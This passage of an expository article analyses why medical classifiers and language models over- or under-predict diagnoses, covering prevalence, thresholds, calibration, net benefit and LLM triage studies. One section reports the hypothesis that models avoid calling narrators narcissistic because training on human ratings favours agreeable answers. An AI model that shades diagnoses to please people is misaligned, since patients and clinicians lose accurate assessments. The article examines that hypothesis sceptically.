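The classifier over-predicts the disease when prevalence is below π* and under-predicts it when prevalence is above π*. For the pneumonia classifier with the 30% threshold, π* is 12/(4 + 12), or 75%, so it would over-predict pneumonia in any clinic where fewer than three quarters of the patients had it. With the 70% threshold, π* is about 6%.

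A classifier with fixed error rates can't predict a disease at the right frequency in two places with different prevalences. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) gives an example from a different field, where a program searches sentences for appeals to values such as security or achievement. A value appears in 14% of sentences in party manifestos and 6% of sentences in the news. The program finds half of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it reports the value in 11.3% of manifesto sentences and 7.7% of news sentences. If each source supplies the same number of sentences, the overall figure is nearly right, at 9.5% instead of 10%. But the program under-predicts the value in manifestos and over-predicts it in news, which shrinks the difference between them from 8 percentage points to 3.6.

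### What a balanced test set can show

Many test sets contain equal numbers of patients with and without the disease. On such a set, the classifier in the table would make 50 errors of each type per 1,000 patients, and McNemar's statistic would be zero. That result is correct for the test set but does not show whether the two error counts would be equal in a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease.

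A balanced set is still a good way to estimate sensitivity, specificity and any measure that depends only on them. Baygin and colleagues sorted 22 common measures by whether they change with prevalence when sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. Eleven stay the same, including balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The eleven that change include accuracy, positive predictive value and the F1 score, which combines positive predictive value with sensitivity. In one scenario, positive predictive value fell from 89% to 0.8% as prevalence fell from 50% to 0.1%.

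The formula above gives the expected over-prediction for a clinic whose prevalence is known. It can also be reversed to estimate an unknown prevalence. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of estimating prevalence from a classifier's output. Suppose the classifier labels 14% of a clinic's patients as having the disease. The first method subtracts the false positive rate from that share and divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which gives (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80 = 5%, the true prevalence. The second uses the predictive values from the balanced test set, where 90% of labelled patients and 10% of unlabelled patients had the disease. It gives 0.14 × 0.90 + 0.86 × 0.10, or 21%. Meertens and colleagues proved that the second method's error grows with the change in prevalence, and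 that a larger test set doesn't remove it.

Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) used real images to measure the effect of prevalence in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, which reports on a competition to detect early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. About one in eight of the 26,408 test images showed such changes. With the threshold set to detect 90% of them, the best program had a positive predictive value of 32%. The organisers then resampled the images to include one with cancerous changes for every 100 without, the ratio they expect in routine surveillance, and the positive predictive value fell to 3.5%. Dividing sensitivity by positive predictive value gives the degree of over-prediction. The program flagged 2.8 times as many images as had cancerous changes in the full set, and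 about 26 times as many at the realistic ratio.

All these conversions assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the clinic as in the test set, but they often differ. A specialist hospital may see more advanced disease, which is easier to recognise, and healthy volunteers are easier to classify correctly than patients whose similar symptoms have another cause. A balanced test set can therefore show how well a classifier recognises the kinds of patient in that set, but only data from the clinic can confirm which error will be more common there.

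### Separation and threshold

A classifier may make many errors because its scores barely distinguish two diseases, or because its threshold is very high or very low. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, measures these two causes separately. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* applies it to doctors deciding whether to refer patients for suspected cancer. The doctor perceives some level of need for referral in each patient and refers everyone above a certain level. In the usual model, these levels follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for patients who need referral and one for those who don't.

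For a classifier, the two measures are

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −½ [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)].

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. The value of d′ is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves, in standard deviations, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means that the classifier gives the diagnosis readily. (Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", a usage that *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* avoids because the word means something else in medicine.)

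| Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 60% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| 60% | 90% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| 65% | 65% | 0.77 | 0 |

The first two classifiers separate the diseases equally well. Their error rates are unequal in opposite directions only because their thresholds are on opposite sides of the midpoint. Under this model, moving the first classifier's threshold would reproduce the second, and setting both thresholds at the midpoint would give each classifier a sensitivity and specificity of about 78%. The third classifier has equal error rates, but its scores separate the diseases poorly, and changing its threshold would not improve the separation.

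Neither formula includes prevalence, so a c of zero means equal error rates, not equal error counts. The classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a c of zero in all four rows of the prevalence table, including the one where it predicts the disease 2.8 times as often as it occurs.

Separating d′ from c depends on the assumption that the two bell curves have equal widths. The two versions of the pneumonia classifier use the same scores, yet d′ is 2.9 at the 30% threshold and 2.5 at the 70% threshold. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, airport screeners' d′ also changed with their threshold. It fell when experimenters told them to flag bags more readily, although a related measure that allows the curves to have unequal widths did not change significantly. If the scores are available, the area under the ROC curve is a safer measure of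 separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than one without it. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that this area requires no assumption about the shape of the curves.

In a small sample, a classifier may miss nobody. Its hit rate is then 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to add one half to the number of patients flagged and one to the total before calculating each rate.

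### Calibrated scores cut at 50%

Calibrated probabilities add up, on average, to the number of patients who have the disease, but labelling everyone above 50% usually gives too few of the rarer diagnosis. Suppose 100 patients each have a 30% risk, and 30 of them turn out to have the disease. The probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the classifier labels nobody because no patient's risk is above 50%.

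The same thing happens less starkly with realistic scores. When a disease is rare, many of its cases are among patients whose risk is 10%, 20% or 40%, and a 50% threshold misses all of them. The few patients above 50% produce too few false positives to match these missed cases. The table shows three thresholds for one set of calibrated scores, again for 1,000 patients with a prevalence of 5%. It assumes bell curves of equal width with a d′ of 2.56, the value for 90% sensitivity and specificity.

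| Risk at the threshold | c | Sensitivity | Specificity | False negatives | False positives | Labels for 50 cases |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0 | 90% | 90% | 5 | 95 | 140 |
| 31% | 0.83 | 67% | 98% | 16 | 16 | 50 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 55% | 99% | 22 | 7 | 35 |

The 50% threshold has the highest accuracy, 97%, but predicts the disease 30% less often than it occurs. At a threshold of 31%, the classifier predicts the disease as often as it occurs but still misses a third of the cases. Neither threshold is necessarily the right choice for patients, since that depends on how harmful each type of error is.

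A threshold can also over-predict a diagnosis. If 10 patients have a 60% risk and 90 have none, a 50% threshold produces 10 labels for 6 expected cases. If nearly all the scores are close to 0% or 100%, the number of labels nearly matches the number of cases. Whether the labels have the right frequency depends on how the probabilities are spread around the threshold, which their average does not show.

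Yeste and Rosso measured the effect of the threshold on 14,569 expert-labelled sentences. With a threshold of 0.5, the model predicted 39% too few mentions of values, though imperfect calibration may explain some of that shortfall. With thresholds that maximised the average F1 score, it predicted 28% too many. They then chose thresholds on separate data so that the model predicted each value as often as the experts had found it. This brought the total to within 1%, with the same average F1 score as before, but the totals for individual languages were still wrong.

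Calibration also depends on prevalence. Suppose a score is calibrated on a balanced test set and then used in a clinic with 5% prevalence. If patients with each diagnosis look the same in both places, the odds of disease at any given score are 19 times lower in the clinic, so a score of 50% means a risk of 5%. A hospital that kept the original threshold would unknowingly be in the situation shown in the first row of the table.

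In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested this on 30 medical image tasks. They trained neural networks, evaluated them on balanced sets, and then applied them to sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration worsened as the imbalance grew, and thresholds tuned on the balanced sets did not transfer to the imbalanced ones. Adjusting the scores to the new prevalence, which requires an estimate of that prevalence but no new labelled images, reduced the error rate by an average of 25%. Only one of 53 publications that had used the same image collections mentioned recalibration. A lower error rate can still leave the errors unbalanced. In the table above, the same adjustment with a 50% threshold would reduce the number of labels from 140 to 35.

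### Normalizing the confusion matrix

With three or more diagnoses, d′ and c no longer summarise the whole matrix. *On the Normalization of Confusion Matrices*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, proposes another way to separate how similar two classes are from how often each one occurs or is predicted. Dividing each row by its total, as in an ordinary error rate, removes the effect of class frequencies in the test set, while dividing each column by its total removes the effect of predicting some classes more often than others. The proposed method, bi-normalization, does both by alternately dividing the rows and columns by their totals until every row and every column adds up to 1.

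Applied to the bowel disease matrix, it gives:

| Reference diagnosis | Predicted no disease | Predicted colitis | Predicted Crohn's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No disease | 74% | 8% | 19% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 6% | 77% | 17% |
| Crohn's disease | 20% | 16% | 64% |

Bi-normalization lowers the share of colitis labelled as Crohn's from 51% to 17% and raises the share of Crohn's labelled as colitis from 3% to 16%. One interpretation is that the two diseases are about equally easy to mistake for each other, and that the network's tendency to predict Crohn's caused the original gap.

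That reading needs care because bi-normalization removes most of the asymmetry by construction. Equal row and column totals guarantee marginal homogeneity, so with only two diagnoses the result is always symmetric. The classifier with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity and one with those figures swapped both end up with 79% correct for each disease, so bi-normalization, like d′, discards the information that c measures. With three diagnoses, the only asymmetry that can remain is circular, with A mistaken for B, B for C and C for A more often than the reverse. The method also can't show why a classifier over-predicted a diagnosis. The paper attributes such errors to imbalanced data, but a hospital that deliberately set a low threshold would produce the same pattern.

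The evidence for the method comes from four collections of small, non-medical images, such as handwritten digits and items of clothing. In each trial, the researchers trained one copy of a network on balanced data and another on imbalanced data, then checked which normalization of the second copy's matrix came closest to the first copy's matrix. They repeated this with 30 random starts at each of five levels of imbalance. Bi-normalization consistently came closest, but every method did worse as the imbalance grew. The method is particularly weak on rare errors, because the rescaling can magnify them. In the bowel disease table, the rescaled figure of 8% for disease-free samples labelled as colitis comes from one sample out of 53.

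## Why a classifier favours one diagnosis

Several causes can produce the same lopsided confusion matrix. When a classifier over-predicts pneumonia, someone may have deliberately set a low threshold, or the doctors who supplied the training labels may have diagnosed pneumonia too often. Other causes are unintended and arise while a classifier learns from patient data or, with a language model, from how the question is worded. These causes need different remedies, since training on more patients will fix one of them but not another.

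### Class imbalance

Most training methods adjust a classifier until it makes as few errors as possible on the training patients. If 75% of those patients have disease A, "A" is a good guess whenever the evidence is unclear, so the classifier will over-predict it.

In an extreme case, a classifier gives everyone the same diagnosis regardless of the evidence. Zuo, Mak and colleagues (2025), in *Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis*, trained a small neural network to detect depression from recorded interviews. Only 31 of the 107 people in the training set were depressed, and ordinary training produced a network that labelled everybody "not depressed". It was right about 70% of the time. A common remedy is to give errors on the rarer class more weight during training. The network trained this way no longer gave everybody the same label, but it got only 60% of 47 new people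 right, fewer than if it had labelled none of them depressed.

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, calculated how large this effect is for the most accurate classifier possible. Their measure, "bias amplification", is the surplus of a diagnosis as a share of all patients, which is 8 percentage points for the pneumonia classifier with the 30% threshold. If the scores follow the equal-width bell curves that d′ describes, and a share p of patients has the more common diagnosis, the surplus of that diagnosis is

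surplus = 1 − p − (1 − p)Φ(β + d′/2) − pΦ(β − d′/2), with β = −ln(p/(1 − p))/d′.

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. The two terms with Φ are the patients who get the rarer label, first those who have the rarer disease and then those who don't. If 75% of patients have the common diagnosis, the formula gives:

| d′ | Patients given the common diagnosis | Surplus (percentage points) |
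|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 99% | 24 |
| 1 | 89% | 14 |
| 2 | 79% | 4 |
| 3 | 76% | 1 |

The surplus is small when the data separate the two diseases well. When they barely do, the classifier gives nearly everybody the common diagnosis.

The formula's predictions can come close to results on real data. In a well-known set of women's diabetes records, 66% did not have diabetes and d′ was 1.15, so the formula predicts a surplus of about 9 points for "no diabetes". A simple trained classifier had a surplus of 8 points. For a set of breast tumours whose diagnoses were easier to separate, the formula predicts 3 points and the classifier had 2. However, the language models that Liu and colleagues tested over-predicted diabetes on what appear to be the same women's records. The direction of the error therefore depends on how a classifier gets its threshold as well as on the records.

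Class imbalance makes a classifier favour whichever diagnosis was more common in training. An investigator can test for this by retraining the classifier with equal numbers of each diagnosis, or with more weight on the rarer one. If it still favours the same diagnosis as strongly as before, something other than class imbalance is the cause.

### Many weak features

Leino and colleagues also found that a classifier can favour one diagnosis even when both are equally common. They studied logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, sets those weights through many small corrections. With few training cases, it gives too much weight to weak features, which are measurements that differ only slightly between the diagnoses compared with how much they vary anyway. One overweighted feature has little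 effect, but if hundreds point toward the same diagnosis, their excess weights add up and the classifier predicts that diagnosis too often.

In one simulation with two equally common classes, each class had one strong feature, and another 1,000 weak features all pointed to the same class. The trained model assigned 74% of cases to that class, although an ideal classifier would have assigned half. In similar simulations, the surplus shrank as the training set grew, because the weights on the weak features fell toward their correct values.

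The effect can be severe in medical data with many measurements. On a prostate cancer dataset, where the larger class made up 51% of cases, the model had a surplus of 47 points and an accuracy of 53%, so nearly all its errors were in the same direction. Setting the weights of all but the most influential features to zero cut the surplus to 10 points and raised accuracy to 90%. Only 44% of the features in the prostate data pointed toward the larger class, though, so the number of features favouring each class can't fully explain the surplus. On a colon cancer dataset, the same change reduced the surplus only from 23.1 points to 22.6.

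To distinguish weak features from class imbalance as the cause, an investigator can train the classifier on more and more patients while keeping the proportions of the diagnoses fixed. A lean due to weak features should shrink, while one due to imbalance should settle at the level given by the formula. Removing weak features can both reduce the lean and improve accuracy, but correcting the lean of an already optimal classifier always reduces accuracy.

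### Features tied to one diagnosis

A classifier can also over-predict a diagnosis when it relies too heavily on one strong feature. Zuo and colleagues give the example of body mass index (BMI) and diabetes. People with diabetes often have a high BMI, but many people with a high BMI don't have diabetes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 adults have diabetes, and that 80 of those 100 and 300 of the other 900 have a high BMI. A classifier that relied on BMI alone would find 80% of the cases, but it would diagnose diabetes in 380 people when only 100 have it.

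Zuo and colleagues call this "class-feature bias", meaning reliance on features that are informative about only some of the classes. Their formal definition doesn't work for two diagnoses, because it requires a feature to change the probability of one class but not the other, which is impossible when the two probabilities must add up to 1. Their simulation illustrates the idea more clearly, using two features. One separated the sick from the healthy in all the data. The other was always near 5 in healthy training cases but near either 0 or 5 in sick ones, so a value near 0 was a sure sign of disease, while a value near 5 meant little.

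After ordinary training on equal numbers of sick and healthy cases, the classifier gave the second feature considerable weight. It classified 85% of each group correctly in the training data, favouring neither diagnosis. On a new test set where the second feature no longer indicated disease, it favoured the healthy diagnosis, classifying 88% of the healthy and 70% of the sick correctly. On another, it favoured the disease diagnosis, classifying 68% of the healthy and about 82% of the sick correctly. When the sick made up only 10% of the training data, the classifier relied even more on the second feature and labelled almost everyone healthy.

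The proposed remedy adds a penalty during training when the average loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are) differs between the two classes. In the balanced simulation, this made the errors in both test sets more even. Zuo and colleagues did not test it on diabetes data, but networks trained this way scored higher than ordinary ones on five small medical datasets covering depression, dementia, breast tumours and diabetic eye disease.

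That is weak evidence that class-feature bias was the cause, since the penalty would help with any cause of unequal losses, including class imbalance. The cleanest test used 100 eye images, half of them from patients with more advanced disease. The penalty raised the average F1 score from 0.621 to 0.633, a gain smaller than the 0.02 to 0.03 variation between training runs. On the dementia recordings, which were also nearly balanced, the score rose from 0.49 to 0.53, hardly better than guessing.

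Class-feature bias should affect which patients are misdiagnosed. If a classifier relies heavily on BMI, most of its false positives will be among heavier people, and how strongly it favours the diagnosis will change in a clinic where BMI is distributed differently. Adding training data from the original clinic won't remove the bias, because BMI is associated with the disease there. Retraining on equal numbers of patients with each diagnosis won't remove it either, as the simulation showed.

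### Labels that language models avoid

A general-purpose language model has no training set of labelled patients whose diagnoses could be counted. It may still be biased towards some diagnoses because of how often and in what tone people write about them, or because of later training that makes its answers more agreeable.

*Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic et al., 2025) compared the diagnoses that 16 language models and six mental health professionals made from seven people's life stories, told in Polish in interviews of about an hour. Three of the narrators had borderline personality disorder, three had narcissistic personality disorder and one was healthy. Four clinicians had confirmed each patient's diagnosis. The models judged each story three times and the professionals judged each once, for a total of 378 diagnoses. Each disorder was the correct diagnosis for 43% of the stories,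 but 54% of the diagnoses given were borderline and 2.65% were narcissistic.

The models and the professionals differed greatly, which the combined figures do not show. The models gave the borderline label 194 times and the narcissistic label only 5 times, when 144 would have been correct for each. They also diagnosed avoidant personality disorder 54 times, although none of the narrators had it. One professional declined to give definite labels. The other five named borderline 10 times and narcissistic 5 times, when 15 would have been correct for each. So the professionals under-predicted both disorders, and the over-prediction of borderline came entirely from the models. The narcissistic label made up 14% of the professionals' diagnoses and 1.5% of the models'.

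Drożdż and colleagues suggest that the models avoid "narcissism" because it is an insult in everyday speech. Developers train models partly on human ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers over ones that call a first-person narrator a narcissist. In support, Drożdż and colleagues note that the models rated the severity of the narcissistic cases correctly 41% of the time, against 22% for the professionals, and so had detected a problem. They attribute the surplus of borderline diagnoses to the larger amount of research on that disorder.

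However, a correct severity rating doesn't show that a model recognised narcissism in particular. The sample is also far smaller than the figure of 378 diagnoses suggests. All 144 model judgements of narcissistic patients concern the same three people, so if two of them told stories that hid their narcissism, nearly every model would miss it for a reason unrelated to stigma. The professionals missed two thirds of these diagnoses as well, and agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. The study shows convincingly that these models, now superseded, rarely called these three people narcissistic, but not how often models miss narcissism in general, and the stigma explanation remains a hypothesis.

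To test whether models miss narcissistic patients because they avoid the word "narcissistic", investigators could leave the word out. They could ask whether a story meets each criterion for the disorder, or give the disorder a neutral code name and supply its definition. If the models then identified the patients, the label would be the obstacle, but if they still missed them, the problem would be recognising the disorder. Retelling the stories in the third person would test whether the models avoid the label partly because it would insult the narrator.

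### Coping, support and missed cases

A model may also mention a patient's symptoms but give other facts more weight. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 555 interviews about stressful experiences, asking whether each person had depression, an anxiety disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or any current mental disorder. The reference diagnoses came from a structured clinical interview. GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest accuracy for depression, 86%, but only 15% of the participants had depression, so always answering "no" would have been 85% accurate.

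The model wrote a short rationale before each answer. In these rationales, Zhu and colleagues counted words about symptoms, impaired functioning, or protective circumstances such as coping, social support and keeping up with work. They then compared patients the model had detected with patients it had missed.

| Average number of matching phrases | Detected | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anxiety: symptoms | 3.52 | 4.20 |
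| Anxiety: protective circumstances | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| PTSD: symptoms | 4.67 | 6.34 |
| Depression: impaired functioning | 0.57 | 0.16 |

GPT-4.1 Mini's rationales contained more symptom words for the patients with anxiety or PTSD it missed than for those it detected. Protective language was associated with "no" answers on all four questions, and language about impairment was associated with "yes" answers on the three specific diagnoses. The model may identify the symptoms but give them less weight when a patient seems to be coping.

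A simpler reading is that a rationale written to justify "no" will naturally mention friends and coping, whatever led to the answer. It may also list symptoms as absent. Zhu and colleagues give an example with "no clear reports of persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness", in which a plain keyword count would probably register three symptoms. They warn that the rationales are not direct evidence of how the model reached its decisions.

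Editing the interviews would be a better test of the cause than analysing the rationales. If adding a sentence about a supportive family changed "yes" to "no" with every symptom unchanged, the model would be giving support too much weight. A general tendency to answer "no" would affect patients with and without that support alike.

### Prompts, languages and answer formats

Changing a language model's instructions can reverse which answer it favours for the same patients. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, asked 15 open models whether clinical notes contained a medical error, such as a wrong diagnosis or treatment. They used two sets of notes in English, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. In a neutral prompt, they asked for an ordinary review, and in a conservative one, they told the model to prefer "no error" when a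 note was incomplete or ambiguous.

Seven of the 15 models flagged most notes under the neutral prompt but only a minority under the conservative one, on at least one set of notes. Eight models also moved between the categories "yes-bias" (flagging at least 60% of notes), balanced and "no-bias" (under 40%) depending on the set. Qwen 3-8B, for example, flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones.

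Language may not be the only reason for such changes. About 64% of the Japanese notes contained an error, compared with half of the Chinese notes, so flagging 69% of the Japanese notes is hardly over-prediction. Llama 3.1-70B's flagging rate also varied within English, from 50% of the notes in one set to 78% in the other. Translating the same notes into each language would isolate the effect of language.

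The notes came in pairs that differed by one sentence, with an error in only one version, and the models saw each version separately. Pairing them separates a preference for "yes" from an ability to find errors, because a model that flags both versions has not told them apart. Random answers would get both versions right 25% of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than that, and at least 13 scored below it under each prompt. The conservative wording changed which mistakes the models made but did not make them good at the task. Zhang and Beheshti also tried GPT-5 mini, a newer proprietary model, on one English set, and it got both versions right in 42% of pairs.

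The number of diagnoses that a prompt allows has a similar effect. *MENTALBENCH* (2026) consists of 24,750 synthetic psychiatric cases covering 23 disorders, and each case has four possible answers. Some cases are ambiguous because they fit two disorders, while others are clear because they include a detail that rules one of the two out. When told to choose one or more answers, open models tended to name too many disorders in the clear cases, and proprietary models too few in the ambiguous ones. Qwen 3 8B correctly answered 55% of the ambiguous cases and 3% of the clear cases, while GPT-5 mini correctly answered 9% and 78%.

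*MENTALBENCH* uses "over-diagnosis" and "under-diagnosis" to mean giving a patient too many or too few diagnoses, which is different from favouring one disease over another. Every model did much better on the clear cases when the prompt allowed only one answer. The models could often pick the best diagnosis but erred in how many they gave. Rerunning the same cases with a different limit on the number of answers reveals this kind of error. More knowledge of the disorders would not necessarily fix it.

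Even the letters that label the answer options can affect a model's ratings. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, combined 11 open models with different prompts, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 "raters". Each rater estimated depression scores for the same 189 people from interviews in the collection that Zuo and colleagues used for their depression network. Lin compared these estimates with a questionnaire that the participants had filled in themselves, on which 30% scored 10 or more out of 24, the usual threshold for further assessment.

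The share of participants flagged ranged from none to all, depending on the rater. For scores that summed separate symptom ratings, the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation, and stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Telling a model to count only symptoms the participant had explicitly reported typically lowered the share flagged by 27 percentage points. Another comparison reversed the answer options, so that "A" meant "not at all" in one version and "nearly every day" in the other. Although the reversal has no clinical meaning and the interviews were identical, it typically moved the share flagged by 21 points, and in one case by 85.

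Most of the variation in how many people a rater flagged came from its offset, the number of points by which it overrated depression on average. This is partly true by construction, since adding points to everyone's score pushes more people over the threshold. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked the participants about equally well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.81 and 0.80. But of every 100 people, 30 of whom had positive questionnaires, the Qwen version would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while the Mistral version would flag 80 and miss one.

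Lin then used the questionnaires of 40 participants to reset each rater's threshold so that the rater flagged the right share of those participants. Among the other participants, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two raters disagreed about a person fell from 40% to 20%. A second set of 86 interviews gave nearly the same results. The remaining disagreement came mostly from differences in how the raters ranked people, which a new threshold can't change.

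The models in this study had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. The larger ones ranked people better, but the share they flagged still varied by tens of percentage points depending on the prompt and format. It is not yet known whether the strongest current models vary as much. Anyone with 40 labelled patients could begin to test this for a particular clinic by rewording the prompt a few times.

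## When unequal harms justify unequal errors

Lin removed over-prediction by resetting each model's threshold so that it flagged the right share of people. But over-prediction is not always a fault. If missing a disease does far more harm than a false alarm, the best threshold will produce many more false alarms than missed cases. Decision theory has a formula for that threshold, so we can check whether the difference in harm justifies a particular imbalance between the two errors.

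### The treatment threshold

Pauker and Kassirer introduced the formula to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study from rural Burkina Faso. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who has a disease with probability p. There are four possible outcomes, and each has a utility, which is a number for how good that outcome is. In the notation of *The threshold model revisited*:

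| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---:|---:|
| Treat | U₁ | U₂ |
| Don't treat | U₃ | U₄ |

The expected utility of treating is pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂, and that of not treating is pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄. Treating is better when

p(U₁ − U₃) > (1 − p)(U₄ − U₂).

The difference U₁ − U₃ is the benefit (B) of treating someone who has the disease, and U₄ − U₂ is the harm (H) of treating someone who doesn't. The two sides are equal at the probability

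p* = H / (H + B).

If a missed disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, B is 10H and the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Among 11 patients with that risk, one has the disease on average. Treating all 11 causes ten false alarms and treating none misses one case, so the two choices are equally bad.

The same reasoning applies to other yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to refer a patient to a hospital. The threshold depends on the treatment as well as the disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with a suspicious lung lesion. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy for the lesion. If no treatment works, B is small and the treatment threshold is high, even for a severe disease.

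In the pneumonia example, each false alarm is also a missed case of heart failure. If missing heart failure is as bad as missing pneumonia, the threshold should be 50%, and the difference in harm does not justify favoring pneumonia.

### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the same ratio of harms to score a classifier on a group of n patients:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p*/(1 − p*).

The factor p*/(1 − p*) equals H/B. At a 9% threshold, this factor is one tenth, so ten false positives cancel out one true positive. Labelling nobody gives a net benefit of zero.

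The table applies this to the calibrated scores from the previous section, with a prevalence of 5% and a d′ (the separation between the two groups' scores) of 2.56. A missed case is treated as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The counts are for 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have the disease.

| Risk at the threshold | False negatives | False positives | Predicted/actual | Accuracy | Net benefit per 10,000 |
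|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 50 | 950 | 2.80 | 90.0% | 355 |
| 9% | 76 | 596 | 2.04 | 93.3% | 364 |
| 31% | 164 | 164 | 1.00 | 96.7% | 320 |
| 50% | 224 | 72 | 0.70 | 97.0% | 269 |

The 9% threshold has the highest net benefit, although it predicts the disease twice as often as it occurs and produces about eight false positives for each missed case. Compared with the 31% threshold, it detects 88 more cases and produces 432 more false positives. That is about five more false positives for each additional case detected, and up to ten would be acceptable.

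Choosing a threshold that balances the errors also implies a judgment about how harmful each error is. The 31% threshold, which makes the two error counts equal, is the best choice only if a missed case is about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. The 5% threshold, which makes the two error rates equal, is best only if a missed case is 19 times as bad. These ratios would change with a different prevalence or d′. A classifier that passes McNemar's test, which checks whether the two error counts differ by more than chance, may therefore have the wrong balance of errors for its patients.

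Net benefit also shows whether a classifier is better than treating everybody. ADNEX, a model for ovarian tumours, has a 10% threshold, so nine false positives cancel one true positive. Among 894 women, it found 414 of 434 malignancies with 164 false positives, which is worth 414 − 164/9, or 396 true positives. Classing all the women as high risk would have been worth 434 − 460/9, or 383. The threshold justifies ADNEX's over-prediction, but its advantage over treating everybody was small in this group, where nearly half the tumours were malignant.

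### Seven language models in a Greek emergency department

Most studies of error asymmetry don't specify a ratio of harms, so they can show that a model makes one kind of error more often than the other, but not whether it should. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti et al., 2026), one of the largest, tested seven language models from 2025 on the records of 39,375 visits to the emergency department of a university hospital in Thessaloniki between June 2024 and July 2025. Each record listed the patient's age and symptoms, plus any vital signs and level of consciousness that the doctor had noted. The models had to choose an urgency level, a clinic and whether to admit the patient. They all received the same prompt, which did not mention how harmful each error would be. Their choices were compared with those of the hospital's physicians.

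For admissions, McNemar's test showed a significant imbalance between false and missed admissions in every model, but the direction varied. Qwen 3 (χ² = 6,162) and DeepSeek v3.1 (χ² = 2,851) made three to five times more false admissions than missed ones, while GPT-5 Thinking (χ² = 749) made more missed admissions than false ones. Nedos and colleagues call this a "dangerous negative bias" in one paragraph but count GPT-5 Thinking among the more balanced models in another, since its χ² is small next to Qwen 3's.

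They give approximate sensitivity and specificity for three models. These values are enough to calculate d′ and the threshold position, c, which is negative when a model admits readily.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 76% | 1.38 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 3 | 79% | 57% | 0.98 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5 Instant | under 25% | 85% | under 0.36 | over 0.85 |

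Claude Sonnet 4's two error rates are almost equal, but it fails McNemar's test because the test compares the number of errors of each type, and the physicians sent most patients home, which left more chances for false admissions. Qwen's figures imply that the physicians admitted about 28% of patients. If so, Claude missed roughly 2,650 admissions and wrongly predicted about 6,550, which gives a χ² of about 1,650. It predicted about 37% more admissions than there were.

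The statistic is also large because the study has many patients. Doubling every cell of a confusion matrix doubles χ². With the same percentages in 80 patients, Claude's χ² would be about 3.5, which is not significant at the 5% level.

The harm of missed admissions probably does not justify Qwen's lean. If a hospital followed Claude's answers but also admitted a random quarter of the patients Claude would send home, specificity would fall to 57%, the same as Qwen's, but sensitivity would rise to 81%, against Qwen's 79%. So for any ratio of harms, either Claude alone or admitting everybody would do less harm than Qwen. This is not certain, because the margin is only two percentage points and the published figures are rounded. But the comparison shows that a lean toward the less harmful error is justified only if the classifier catches enough extra cases to outweigh the harm of its extra false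 alarms.

The physicians' decisions are a weak reference for judging the models' errors. Nobody followed the patients afterwards, so a "false admission" may be a patient whom the physicians wrongly sent home. The physicians also examined the patients, while the models had only the notes. Most importantly, the physicians applied their own threshold for admission. McNemar's test shows that Qwen admitted patients more readily than they did, but it doesn't show whether their threshold was right.

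The direction of the models' errors also depended on the question. All seven models rated patients as more urgent on average than the physicians had, including both versions of GPT-5, even though those two recommended too few admissions.

### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises the public on how soon to see a doctor. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it that month with 60 clinician-written case descriptions. They ran each description in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient repeated a friend's or relative's opinion of the symptoms. The service had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department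 now.

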